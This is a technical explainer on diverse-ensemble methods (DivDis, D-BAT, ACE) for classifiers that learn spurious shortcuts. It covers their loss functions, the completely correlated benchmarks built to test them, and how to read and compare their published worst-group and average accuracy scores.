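# How diverse ensembles score on spurious-correlation benchmarks

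## Spurious correlations, diverse ensembles and worst-group accuracy

A spurious correlation is a pattern in training data that predicts the label without being part of what the label means. Cows are usually photographed on grass, so an image classifier can tell cows from camels fairly well by the grass, but it will then misclassify a cow on sand. The grass is a spurious feature, or shortcut, and the animal is the core feature, which the label should track. Similarly, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors insert to treat it, and a classifier that detects the drain does badly on patients who have not yet been treated.

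Most remedies rely on giving more weight to the few training examples that go against the shortcut (the cows on sand). Diversify-then-disambiguate methods are meant for training data that contain no such examples. They train several classifiers that all fit the labels but disagree on unlabeled inputs, then use a handful of extra labels to pick the classifier with the intended rule. The three main methods are DivDis (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022, *Diversify and Disambiguate*); D-BAT (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022, *Agree to Disagree*); and ACE (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*).

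### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Waterbirds is the usual benchmark. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of land or water (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and most birds in the training set appear against the matching background.

A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups. In the majority groups the shortcut agrees with the label (landbirds on land, waterbirds on water), and in the minority groups it does not. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

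The table shows the scores of two invented classifiers on a test set with the same group sizes as the training set. One uses only the background, and the other uses both the bird and the background.

| Group | Images | Background only: correct | Mixture: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,498 (100%) | 3,463 (99.0%) |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0 (0%) | 147 (79.9%) |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0 (0%) | 34 (60.7%) |
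| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 (100%) | 1,004 (95.0%) |
| Average over all images | 4,795 | 95.0% | 96.9% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 60.7% |

The background classifier knows nothing about birds and still gets 95% of the images right. (Anyone checking these counts should know that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, print the same four numbers with the two kinds of bird exchanged, and so does the appendix of the DivDis paper. The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset and name waterbirds on land as the smallest group.)

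To get worst-group accuracy, compute the accuracy inside each group separately and report the lowest. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, write the same thing as an error:

$$\text{worst-group error} = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\;\big|\;g\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output, $y$ the true label and $g$ the group; worst-group accuracy is one minus this error. The formula ignores group size by design, but accuracy estimates are noisier for small groups. In a group of 56 images, one extra mistake lowers the accuracy by 1.8 points. The lowest of several noisy estimates also tends to fall below the lowest true accuracy, so small test groups bias the score slightly downward.

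Real networks behave much like the mixture column. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the label is hair color and the shortcut is gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. On MultiNLI, where a language model judges whether one sentence follows from another and negation words are the shortcut, they were 82.5% and 65.7%. All three models had fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group, so the failure was not visible in the training accuracy.

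Average accuracy also depends on the group proportions in the test set, so it is hard to interpret without them. If the four groups in the table were equally large, the background classifier would average 50% and the mixture classifier 83.6%.

### Incomplete and complete correlation

In the original Waterbirds dataset by Sagawa and colleagues, bird type and background are not perfectly correlated. In 240 images, 5% of the training set, the bird appears against the background usually paired with the other type. A classifier that depends on the background gets these images wrong, which raises its training loss, so a training method can find them and increase their weight.

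Removing the 240 Waterbirds training images in which the bird and background don't match makes the correlation complete. Lee and colleagues made such versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI and added -CC to their names, as in Waterbirds-CC. In Waterbirds-CC, classifying by the bird and classifying by the background give the same output, and so the same loss, on every training image. The two rules therefore also tie on the average loss, any reweighted average, the loss of the worst group still present, and accuracy on held-out images from the same source. More images of the same kind would not distinguish the rules, since each new label would agree with both.

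Lee and colleagues formalize this with an ε-optimal set, which contains all classifiers whose expected loss on the source distribution (the source of the labeled training data) is at most ε. When the correlation is complete, the set contains the shortcut classifier even at ε = 0. Source data can show that a classifier belongs to the set but cannot rank its members.

Which classifier training produces depends on the network's own tendency, usually toward the simpler feature, which researchers call simplicity bias. Kirichenko and colleagues measured its effect by training a ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet photographs, in the ordinary way on several versions of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when the background carried no information, 73.8% at the usual 95% correlation, and 38.4% when the correlation was complete. Lee and colleagues got just 7.0% for ordinary training on Waterbirds-CC,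 their own completely correlated version. The two teams' results differ by about 30 points on what looks like the same quantity, so comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers.

The network that scored 38.4% had still learned a good deal about birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose to 94%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds. They found something similar on dominoes, which are images made by joining two pictures, usually from different datasets, each of which can predict the label. When the shortcut was a digit that correlated completely with the label, ordinary training gave 0% worst-group accuracy. Even then, a simple classifier fitted to the network's internal features could recover the core feature when the other half was a second digit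 or a piece of clothing, but it was much less successful when the other half was a photograph of a car or a truck.

So in many cases the network has both features available and lacks only information about which one to use, which has to come from outside the labeled training data. Diversify-then-disambiguate methods get it from unlabeled target data, which are examples drawn from the conditions in which the classifier will have to work, and from labels for a few of those examples. The unlabeled data are useful only if the shortcut and the core feature sometimes imply different labels. The share of unlabeled examples on which they do is the mix rate, $r$. In a target set where half the birds stand in front of the wrong background, $r$ is 0.5.

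### The two stages

The diversify stage produces the candidates. In DivDis it runs as follows.

1. Build one network with several heads. A head is an output layer with its own weights, and all heads share the layers below, so each head is a classifier of its own at little extra cost. Two heads are the default.
2. Draw a batch of labeled source examples and a batch of unlabeled target examples.
3. On the source batch, compute the ordinary classification loss for every head. This keeps all heads accurate on the training labels.
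4. On the target batch, compute a disagreement loss, which is high when the heads give outputs that are too closely related.
5. Add the two with chosen weights, update the network, and repeat until the losses stop falling.

Lee and colleagues observed this on a toy problem with two-dimensional points. For roughly the first hundred steps, the heads fitted the labels and had nearly the same decision boundary. Then the disagreement loss began to fall and the boundaries diverged, until one head used the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. Each step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary training step, because the network must process two batches.

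At the end of the stage both heads fit the source labels, so source accuracy can't show which of them uses the bird. To choose a head in the disambiguate stage, Lee and colleagues rank the target examples by how far apart the heads' predictions are, ask for the true labels of the top $m$ (16 in most of their experiments), and keep the head that gets the most of them right. With two classes and two heads that flatly disagree, exactly one head is right on each such example, so a single label can be enough, as it was on dominoes.

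One can also label target examples at random, which has the practical advantage that the labeling can happen before any training. It takes more labels, because on many random examples the heads agree and the label is no help in choosing. Lee and colleagues give a bound for this case. With $N$ heads, a gap $\Delta$ between the target error of the best head and that of the runner-up, and a tolerated probability $\delta$ of picking wrongly, it is enough to have

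$$m = \frac{2\,\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels. For two heads, a 50-point gap and a 5% chance of error, that comes to 36 labels. For a 10-point gap it comes to 877. The bound is a guarantee for the worst case, and in practice 32 random labels were sufficient on dominoes.

A third option uses no target labels. A person looks at heat maps of the image regions that drive each head's output and keeps the head whose map covers the right object. This works when the features sit in different parts of the image, as they do in dominoes, and the person knows which object is right.

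Other papers make this choice differently, which affects how to interpret their scores. Pagliardini and colleagues keep whichever of two models has the higher validation accuracy. When the shortcut and the core feature are completely correlated in training, this can distinguish the models only if the validation set contains examples where the two features disagree. In their main comparison, Daniels and colleagues use labeled test data to match heads to features. Their scores therefore measure how well the best available assignment performs, without accounting for what it takes to find it.

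### Three disagreement losses

All three methods add a term for the unlabeled data to the ordinary classification loss. They differ in how much disagreement they target.

**DivDis** uses mutual information, a measure of how much one head's output reveals about the other's. For heads $i$ and $j$ with predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ on the target data,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

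where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The loss compares how often each pair of predictions really occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent. It is zero when they are.

Suppose two confident heads each predict "waterbird" on half of the target images. If they agree on every image, the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) each occur half the time, while independence would give every pair a probability of one quarter. The loss is $2\times\tfrac12\ln(\tfrac12/\tfrac14)=\ln 2$, about 0.69. If they disagree on every image, the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) each occur half the time and the loss is again $\ln 2$. If they disagree on a random half of the images, all four pairs have probability one quarter and the loss is zero. At 10% disagreement, the loss is about 0.37.

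Lee and colleagues deliberately use a mutual information penalty, which is as high for total disagreement as for total agreement. They point out that a head that inverts another head's output disagrees with it on every input but depends on the same feature, so it is useless as a second hypothesis.

The measure has a loophole, though. A head that outputs the same class for every target image reveals nothing about any other head, so its mutual information is zero. DivDis closes it with a second term on each head's label balance:

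$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the label distribution that the experimenter expects in the target data, often just the one in the source data. The complete objective has three parts,

$$C + \lambda_1 M + \lambda_2 B$$

where $C$ is the usual cross-entropy on source labels, added up over the heads, $M$ is the mutual information added up over the pairs of heads, and $B$ is the balance term added up over the heads. The experimenter tunes the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

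**D-BAT** scores agreement one input at a time. If model 1 gives class 0 the probability $p_1^{(0)}$ on some unlabeled input, and so on, the penalty on that input is

$$\mathcal{A} = -\ln\big(p_1^{(0)}p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)}p_2^{(0)}\big)$$

The sum in the brackets is the probability that the two models would give different answers if each sampled its answer from its own distribution. If both models are 90% sure of the same class, the sum is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 and the penalty is $-\ln(0.18)$, about 1.71. If the second model instead gives 90% to the opposite class, the sum is 0.82 and the penalty is about 0.20. The penalty is zero only when both models are certain and predict opposite classes.

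Pagliardini and colleagues train D-BAT's separate networks one after another, having found that training them together was unstable. The first network trains in the ordinary way and usually learns the shortcut. The second then minimizes its own classification loss plus a weight $\alpha$ times the penalty, while the first stays fixed. With more than two classes, they merge all but one into an "other" class and apply the same formula.

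Pagliardini and colleagues also prove a small theorem that shows why this should work. Suppose color and shape both match the label on every training example, and the first model has learned color. The second model has to match the label wherever color and shape agree, and disagree with the first model wherever they don't. Only a classifier based on shape does both. They note that the argument needs unlabeled examples in which color and shape disagree.

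Under the same formula, a second model that can tell source inputs from target inputs can solve D-BAT's objective perfectly by copying the first model on source inputs and contradicting it on target inputs. DivDis penalizes this inverted head. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to produce diverse features when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature.

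**ACE** puts pressure on only some of the unlabeled inputs. The experimenter first assumes a minimum mix rate, $\bar r$. With two heads there are two ways to disagree: head 1 says 0 and head 2 says 1, or the reverse. For each way, ACE multiplies the two heads' probabilities to get the chance that an input belongs there, and selects the $k$ inputs with the highest values. Those inputs then get the disagreeing answers as if they were true labels:

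$$\mathcal{L}_T = \frac{1}{k_{01}}\sum_{x\in \text{top}_{01}}\big[-\ln p_1^{(0)}-\ln p_2^{(1)}\big] + \frac{1}{k_{10}}\sum_{x\in \text{top}_{10}}\big[-\ln p_1^{(1)}-\ln p_2^{(0)}\big]$$

By default, the assumed mix rate $\bar r$ is split evenly between the two ways the heads can disagree. In a batch of 64 unlabeled inputs, $\bar r = 0.5$ selects 16 inputs for each way, and $\bar r = 0.1$ selects 3. The other inputs add nothing to the loss. If two heads are both 90% sure of the same class, their loss on that input is 1.71 under D-BAT but normally zero here, because other inputs rank above it. If $\bar r$ is set so high that the input is selected, its loss is $-\ln(0.9)-\ln(0.1)$, about 2.41, and training pushes the heads to disagree where they may have been right to agree.

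Early in training, the selected inputs are those on which the heads happen to differ slightly, and the loss widens these differences. Daniels and colleagues therefore raise $\bar r$ gradually from zero so that the first selections are small. Both heads can train together on a shared network because the selected answers are fixed targets at each step. When one kind of disagreement is much rarer than the other, as in CelebA, which has few blond men, they use a variant that ranks inputs of both kinds together and selects the most disputed.

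The worked numbers suggest that, for balanced classes, DivDis assumes a mix rate near one half in the target data, D-BAT assumes a rate of one, and ACE assumes only that the rate is above a set minimum. None of the three losses ties the disagreement to a feature a person would recognize. Daniels and colleagues list this as one of ACE's limits, since the heads can learn to disagree about something unrelated while still fitting the source labels.

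### ERM, Group DRO, JTT and DFR

Published tables usually set these methods beside four others, which need different labels.

**Empirical risk minimization (ERM)** is ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss over the training examples. It needs only a class label for each example and is the baseline in nearly every table.

**Group DRO**, from Sagawa and colleagues, minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. It keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss. It needs a group label on every training example, so Waterbirds needs labels for the background as well as the bird. It also needs unusually strong regularization (measures that stop a network from fitting its training data perfectly), because a network that fits every group perfectly leaves no group with a high training loss to reduce. On CelebA with standard settings,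 Group DRO and ERM both scored 41.1% in the worst group. When training stopped early, Group DRO reached 88.3% and ERM 25.0%.

**JTT** ("just train twice"), from Liu and colleagues, first trains an ERM model for a limited number of steps and collects the training examples it gets wrong. Many of these come from minority groups. JTT then trains a second model on the same data, with each collected example repeated $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times. It needs no group labels for training, but it needs them on a small validation set to choose the number of steps and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$.

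**DFR** (deep feature reweighting), from Kirichenko and colleagues, also starts with an ERM model. It freezes every layer except the last, which it refits by logistic regression on a small held-out set with the same number of examples from each group. It needs class labels for the training set, and both class and group labels for the held-out set.

Complete correlation affects these methods unequally. Group DRO minimizes the worst loss over the groups in its training set, and without minority groups, a model that relies on the shortcut does well on all of them. JTT has no minority examples to collect, so its first model's errors have some other cause. DFR is less affected because its small balanced set supplies labeled minority examples, and it can succeed wherever the frozen features still contain the core feature. This makes it the closest rival to the diversify-then-disambiguate methods,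 which also rely on a few labeled examples from outside the training set.

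## Building a training set in which shortcut and core feature always agree

Testing a diversify-then-disambiguate method requires completely correlated source data, unlabeled target data, a few target labels, and a test set that contains every group. The source data are easy to make by deleting the images in which the shortcut and core feature disagree. Published versions differ more in the attributes they use and in their unlabeled data, so two experiments under the same dataset name can be quite different tasks.

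### Waterbirds-CC

Removing the 240 minority images from the Waterbirds training set leaves 4,555. Lee and colleagues use the original validation set, with labels hidden, as unlabeled target data. Pagliardini and colleagues report that half of each kind of bird in that set appears on land and half on water. Daniels and colleagues put the two mismatched groups at about 40% and 10% of their Waterbirds target data, so with an even split the two matched groups would also be about 40% and 10%.

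| Group | Original training set | Waterbirds-CC training set | Unlabeled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,498 | about 40% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0 | about 40% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0 | about 10% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | about 10% |

The DivDis appendix swaps the two birds, which doesn't affect anyone who filters the image files by their group labels but does matter for the balance term in the DivDis loss. Someone who copied the expected label distribution from the appendix would push both heads toward calling 77% of the images waterbirds, when nearly 80% show landbirds. Opening a few images from the group of 56 is enough to check which bird it contains.

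Papers also differ in which version of Waterbirds they use. Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on the standard version, which keeps its 240 minority images, so their score does not measure performance under complete correlation. Daniels and colleagues ran ACE on both the standard and the completely correlated versions.

Another choice is the mix rate of the unlabeled data. It is 0.5 in the validation set, and Daniels and colleagues also built versions at 0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.0. They kept the ratio between the two mismatched groups fixed, so at a mix rate of 0.1 about 8% of the images are landbirds on water and 2% are waterbirds on land. Changing the mix rate by deleting images also shrinks the dataset. Going from 0.5 to 0.1 means deleting eight of every nine mismatched images, which leaves about 56% of the set, and going from 0.5 to 1.0 leaves half. Unless every version is cut to the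 same size, a change in score could come partly from having less data.

Experiments can also easily use the validation images twice. Pagliardini and colleagues train on the Waterbirds validation images as unlabeled data, then use validation accuracy to choose the weight of the disagreement penalty and the better of the two models. The 16 labels for DivDis come from the same pool used to train its heads to disagree. The methods allow this, but anyone who also wants to tune settings on labeled target data should set aside some of the validation images first.

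### CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC

CelebA labels each face with 40 attributes, so one can make many completely correlated datasets from it. Lee and colleagues made four, and Daniels and colleagues made a fifth. The two teams also built different versions of MultiNLI.

| Dataset | Built by | Label | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-CC-1 | Lee and colleagues | Mouth slightly open | Wearing lipstick |
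| CelebA-CC-2 | Lee and colleagues | Attractive | Smiling |
| CelebA-CC-3 | Lee and colleagues | Wavy hair | High cheekbones |
| CelebA-CC-4 | Lee and colleagues | Heavy makeup | Big lips |
| CelebA-CC | Daniels and colleagues | Blond or dark hair | Gender |
| MultiNLI-CC | Lee and colleagues | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation words |
| Multi-NLI-CC-Binary | Daniels and colleagues | Contradiction or not | Negation words |

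None of the four pairs from Lee and colleagues is the usual CelebA task of hair color and gender. Their plot of accuracy against the number of target labels is titled only "CelebA-CC", without the pair's number. Some of their labels, such as "attractive", are matters of opinion, which probably limits any classifier's accuracy.

The pair of attributes doesn't fully define the dataset either. Lee and colleagues remove "the two minority groups" from each pair without naming them, so to rebuild CelebA-CC-1, one has to count the faces in all four combinations of mouth and lipstick and see which are more common. Daniels and colleagues do specify that their source data contain only blond women and dark-haired men.

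"Minority" can be misleading here. In Daniels and colleagues' CelebA target data at a mix rate of 0.5, dark-haired women are about 49% of the images, dark-haired men 37%, blond women 13% and blond men 1%. (They publish the two mismatched shares; the other two follow from their label totals.) Dark-haired women are a minority group only in the sense that the shortcut gives the wrong label for them. Blond men are so rare that a batch of 64 unlabeled images has about an even chance of containing none, so a method that looks for both kinds of disagreement in every batch will often look for one that isn't there.

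Deleting groups can also change the balance of the labels. If the training set has the same proportions as the part of the target data where shortcut and label agree, about 26% of the faces in the CelebA-CC source set are blond, against 14% of the target faces. The gap is much larger in the two-class MultiNLI. Most contradictions contain no negation word, so the filter removes them, leaving contradictions as about 7% of the source examples but half of the target examples. A DivDis balance term set from the source labels is therefore nearly right for Waterbirds-CC but far off for this version of MultiNLI. Lee and colleagues list weights of 0 and 10 for the balance term on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, but only 0 and 0.1 on their own MultiNLI-CC.

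The shortcut in the three-class MultiNLI is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". In the training set it fully predicts whether a pair is a contradiction, but it does not distinguish entailment from neutral, so even a head that uses the shortcut has to learn something else about the sentences to fit the labels. Daniels and colleagues remove this problem by merging entailment and neutral into one class. Raw accuracies on the two versions are not comparable, because random guessing scores 33.3% with three classes and 50% with two.

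The contents of the three-class source set are also not quite certain. Lee and colleagues say they keep the majority groups, which would naturally mean contradictions with negation words and the other two classes without them. But Daniels and colleagues list deleting contradictions without negation as one difference between their version and the earlier one.

### Dominoes, collages and colored MNIST

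With synthetic images, the experimenter controls every combination and can make as many examples as needed. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) introduced the dominoes format in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. The best-known version joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. To build it:

1. Join each zero to a car for the first class and each one to a truck for the second. This is the source set.
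2. Take zeros, ones, cars and trucks that are not in the source set and join them at random. With the labels hidden, these are the unlabeled target data, with a mix rate of 0.5.
3. Make a test set in the same way from further images, labeled by the vehicle.

The experimenter, not the source set, determines that the vehicle is the core feature, and chooses it because it is harder to learn than the digit. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that a model can tell zeros from ones by the brightness of the middle pixels.

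Pagliardini and colleagues made two more versions with the same digits, one using coats and dresses from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and the other using the digits 7 and 9. Daniels and colleagues describe the clothing as tops and bottoms, so someone rebuilding the data from their description could choose different garments.

A more important difference is in the unlabeled data. Pagliardini and colleagues run each dominoes experiment once with unlabeled examples from the test distribution, and once with pictures of other things, such as frogs and cats in place of cars and trucks. The second set has no mix rate, because the core feature (car or truck) implies no label for a frog. This set is also easier to tell apart from the source data, so D-BAT's models can disagree on it without learning to recognize the vehicle.

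*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) introduced collages, which extend the idea to four features. Each image is a two-by-two grid with one tile each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and in training all four tiles predict the label. Lee and colleagues use four test sets. In each, a different tile determines the label and the other three are uncorrelated with it. For each tile, they report the best accuracy that any head reaches. The original collages are 16 by 16 pixels, so each tile is 8 by 8 and loses much of its detail. Lee and colleagues list an upper bound of 68.7% for the CIFAR-10 tile. They also made a 32-by-32 version, and scores on the two sizes are not directly comparable.

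Colored MNIST exists in two very different forms. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original, which has two classes, digits 0–4 and digits 5–9, and deliberately mislabels a quarter of the images. Color agrees with the label more often than the digit's shape does, but not always, so a classifier that uses either feature alone makes training errors.

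The version by Pagliardini and colleagues has ten classes, one for each digit, and no label noise. In the training set, each digit has its own color (every 1 is pink and every 5 is orange), so color and shape both predict every label perfectly. In the test set the colors are random. If all ten colors are equally likely, color indicates the wrong digit nine times out of ten, so the mix rate is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the usual dominoes. The high mix rate suits D-BAT, which rewards disagreement on every input.

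Another variant uses the digits 5 to 9 in random colors as the unlabeled data. This requires removing those digits from the training and test sets, which leaves five classes and raises the accuracy of random guessing from 10% to 20%.

Points in a square take less compute than images and can serve as a first check of an implementation. Lee and colleagues draw source points from two opposite quadrants and target points from all four, so the horizontal and vertical coordinates both predict the source labels. Daniels and colleagues replaced the evenly spread points with four tight clusters. This leaves wide empty spaces between the groups, where ACE is designed to put its decision boundaries. Clustered data may better model distinct features like cars and trucks, but they also suit ACE better than the original data do.

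### Converting between mix ratio, mix rate and spurious ratio

Three papers use similar measures on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues vary the "mix ratio" of the labeled training data in their dominoes experiments. Daniels and colleagues vary the "mix rate" of the unlabeled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, compare DivDis and D-BAT while varying the "spurious ratio" of the unlabeled data. This ratio is the share of examples on which the shortcut gives the correct label, and it can be computed for any dataset.

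| Measure | Data it describes | Value 0 | Value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix ratio (Lee and colleagues) | Labeled training data | Features always agree | Same distribution as the target data |
| Mix rate (Daniels and colleagues) | Unlabeled data | Features always agree | Features always disagree |
| Spurious ratio (Benoit and colleagues) | Mainly unlabeled data | Features always disagree | Features always agree |

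With a single shortcut, the mix rate $r$ and the spurious ratio $s$ add up to one:

$$r = 1 - s$$

If 250 of 1,000 unlabeled dominoes join a zero to a truck or a one to a car, the mix rate is 0.25 and the spurious ratio is 0.75. A completely correlated training set has a mix ratio of 0, whatever the unlabeled data look like. The mix rate and spurious ratio of the unlabeled data are equal only at 0.5, which is also the most common setting, so a mistake in converting between them can go unnoticed until someone compares the ends of two plots. The left end of a plot by Benoit and colleagues, at a spurious ratio of 0, corresponds to the right end of one by Daniels and colleagues.

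The mix ratio is harder to convert because Lee and colleagues define only its two endpoints. A mix ratio of 0.1 most naturally means that a tenth of the training examples come from the target distribution and the rest are completely correlated. If the features disagree on half of the target examples, they disagree on 5% of the training examples (0.1 × 0.5), the same share as in ordinary Waterbirds.

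Some papers report correlation instead of mix rate. For two balanced classes with a balanced shortcut, the correlation coefficient is $1-2r$, where $r$ is the mix rate, so a mix rate of 0.25 means a correlation of 0.5 and a mix rate of 0.5 means no correlation. The formula fails for unbalanced data. In the CelebA target data of Daniels and colleagues, hair color and gender are still correlated at a mix rate of 0.5, because with the same totals of blond people and of women, they would disagree on 59% of the images if they were independent.

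The simple conversion also fails when there are several shortcuts. Daniels and colleagues define the mix rate generally as the share of examples on which at least two features disagree. In a collage with four independent tiles, all four agree in 2 of the 16 equally likely combinations, so the mix rate is 14/16, or 0.875, even though each shortcut tile has a spurious ratio of 0.5 with respect to the core tile. For collages, it is clearer to give the rate for each pair of tiles.

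### Benchmarks with one known shortcut

Apart from the collages, all these datasets have one shortcut that the experimenter either added or picked from a list. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) criticize this practice in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, arguing that real images often contain several shortcuts at once and that a method that makes a classifier rely less on one can make it rely more on another. As an alternative, they built UrbanCars, a dataset of car pictures in which both the background and a nearby object are shortcuts.

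The objection is serious for diversify-then-disambiguate methods because they usually have two heads. If the training labels fit one core feature and two shortcuts, the heads can satisfy the disagreement loss by each learning a different shortcut. Both heads are then wrong, and no number of target labels in the disambiguate stage can fix that. More heads might help, but the experimenter would need some idea of how many features there are. Worst-group accuracy might not reveal the problem, because it covers only the groups the experimenter defined.

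Lee and colleagues also ran two tests on medical images with less artificial data. One uses the chest X-rays in which a drain gives away the collapsed lung. The drains occur naturally, but the researchers sampled the unlabeled images so that half showed a drain. This required knowing which X-rays showed one, information that isn't available for an unknown shortcut. The task in the other test, Camelyon17, is to detect tumors in tissue images, and the target images come from a hospital that is absent from the labeled data. The shortcut there is unidentified, so the experimenter can't remove minority groups or compute worst-group accuracy and can only measure average accuracy at the new hospital.

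## Scores on dominoes, collages and colored MNIST

Constructed images make it easy to tell which feature a classifier has learned, because the experimenter can work out in advance what a classifier relying on each feature should score. A domino is matched if the digit and the picture beside it imply the same label, and mismatched otherwise. When the two kinds are equally common, a classifier that uses only the digit has an average accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. On the ten-class colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only the color scores about 10%. Nearly all the published figures for these datasets are averages over test images with a random shortcut, so they don't directly give worst-group accuracy.

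### DivDis on digits and vehicles

Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on dominoes whose digits and vehicles were completely correlated, with a weight of 10 on each of the two extra terms in its loss. The chosen head labeled over 75% of the vehicles correctly, while ERM, Group DRO and JTT did no better than random guessing.

The gap between DivDis and ERM closes as the mix ratio of the training data rises, because each labeled mismatched domino gives even a single classifier direct evidence against relying on the digit. At a mix ratio of 1, half of the labeled dominoes are mismatched, and ERM does about as well as DivDis. The accuracy there also shows how well the network can classify small photographs of cars and trucks without a shortcut, so it is a better ceiling for the 75% than 100% is.

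A head with an average accuracy of 75% might ignore the digit and classify 75% of vehicles correctly in every group. Or it might use the digit to get all the matched dominoes right and get only half of the mismatched ones right, in which case its worst-group accuracy is at most 50%. Heat maps for seven source images support the first reading, since one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle. Accuracies for each group would be better evidence.

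One actively chosen label was enough to find the better head, even though that head is far from perfect. The image the heads disagree on most is probably a mismatched domino, and the digit head is wrong on all of those. Labeling 32 random images was also enough, although the theoretical bound requires 141 labels for heads with 75% and 50% accuracy and a 5% chance of error.

### D-BAT on colored MNIST and two kinds of dominoes

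Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with two models, both versions of LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s. The table gives the average test accuracy in percent and the standard deviation over five random seeds for each choice of unlabeled data.

| Dataset | Unlabeled data | Guessing | ERM | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ten digits | Test distribution | 10 | 12.3 ± 0.7 | 90.2 ± 3.7 |
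| Colored MNIST, digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 in random colors | 20 | 27.1 ± 2.8 | 90.1 ± 1.9 |
| Digit and clothing | Test distribution | 50 | 52.9 ± 0.1 | 94.8 ± 0.3 |
| Digit and clothing | Other garments | 50 | 52.9 ± 0.1 | 89.0 ± 0.6 |
| Digit and vehicle | Test distribution | 50 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 73.3 ± 1.2 |
| Digit and vehicle | Frogs, cats and other classes | 50 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 58.0 ± 0.6 |

Each D-BAT score is for one model, the better of the two on a validation set where the shortcut is random. The first model is an ordinary ERM model that scores near chance, so the second is in effect always chosen. This selection uses a set of labeled examples in which the features disagree, whereas DivDis used only one such example.

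Pagliardini and colleagues give no ensemble scores for these datasets, and such scores would be hard to interpret. Suppose one model uses only the digit, the other recognizes the vehicle perfectly, and both are fully confident. Their averaged prediction is a tie on every mismatched domino. If ties are broken at random, the pair scores 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%. A score of 75% on dominoes can come from a mediocre single model or from an ensemble with one perfect member, so anyone quoting it should say which.

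With unrelated images, the score on colored MNIST doesn't fall, although the version with five digits is also an easier task. The clothing score falls by 6 points and the vehicle score by 15, which leaves the vehicle model only 8 points above guessing. One likely reason is that unrelated images are easier to tell apart from the training images. The drop might also be larger for vehicles because they are the hardest feature to learn, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

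Anyone checking a reproduction should use the figures in the table. In an appendix, Pagliardini and colleagues report a 38-point gain from unrelated images for clothing, but the table implies 36. They also report a 28-point gain there for dominoes that join two digits.

D-BAT's good performance on randomly paired dominoes is a little surprising. Half of the dominoes are matched, and on those the penalty pushes the second model to disagree with the first, while the training labels push it to agree. The classification loss evidently outweighed the penalty. The penalty's weight probably matters, and Pagliardini and colleagues had to vary it between 1 and 0.000001 across their experiments, with larger values for small networks such as LeNet.

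On vehicles, D-BAT's 73.3% is close to DivDis's 75%, but the networks and the ways of choosing a model differ, so the figures don't show which method is better. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity, and they test this on a toy task with points in a square. They fix one classifier with a horizontal boundary and rotate the boundary of the other. Their disagreement score is best when the rotated boundary is vertical, which is the intended answer. Mutual information is lowest when that boundary is diagonal.

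However, they took the unlabeled points only from the two quadrants where the coordinates imply different labels, so the mix rate was 1. Lee and colleagues used all four quadrants, for a mix rate of 0.5. With all four, a horizontal and a vertical boundary produce every pair of answers equally often, so their mutual information is zero. A horizontal and a diagonal boundary agree on three-quarters of the points, which gives about 0.13. Minimizing mutual information then selects the vertical boundary too. The objection holds for data where the features always disagree, but not for randomly paired dominoes. Benoit and colleagues vary the mix rate for both methods.

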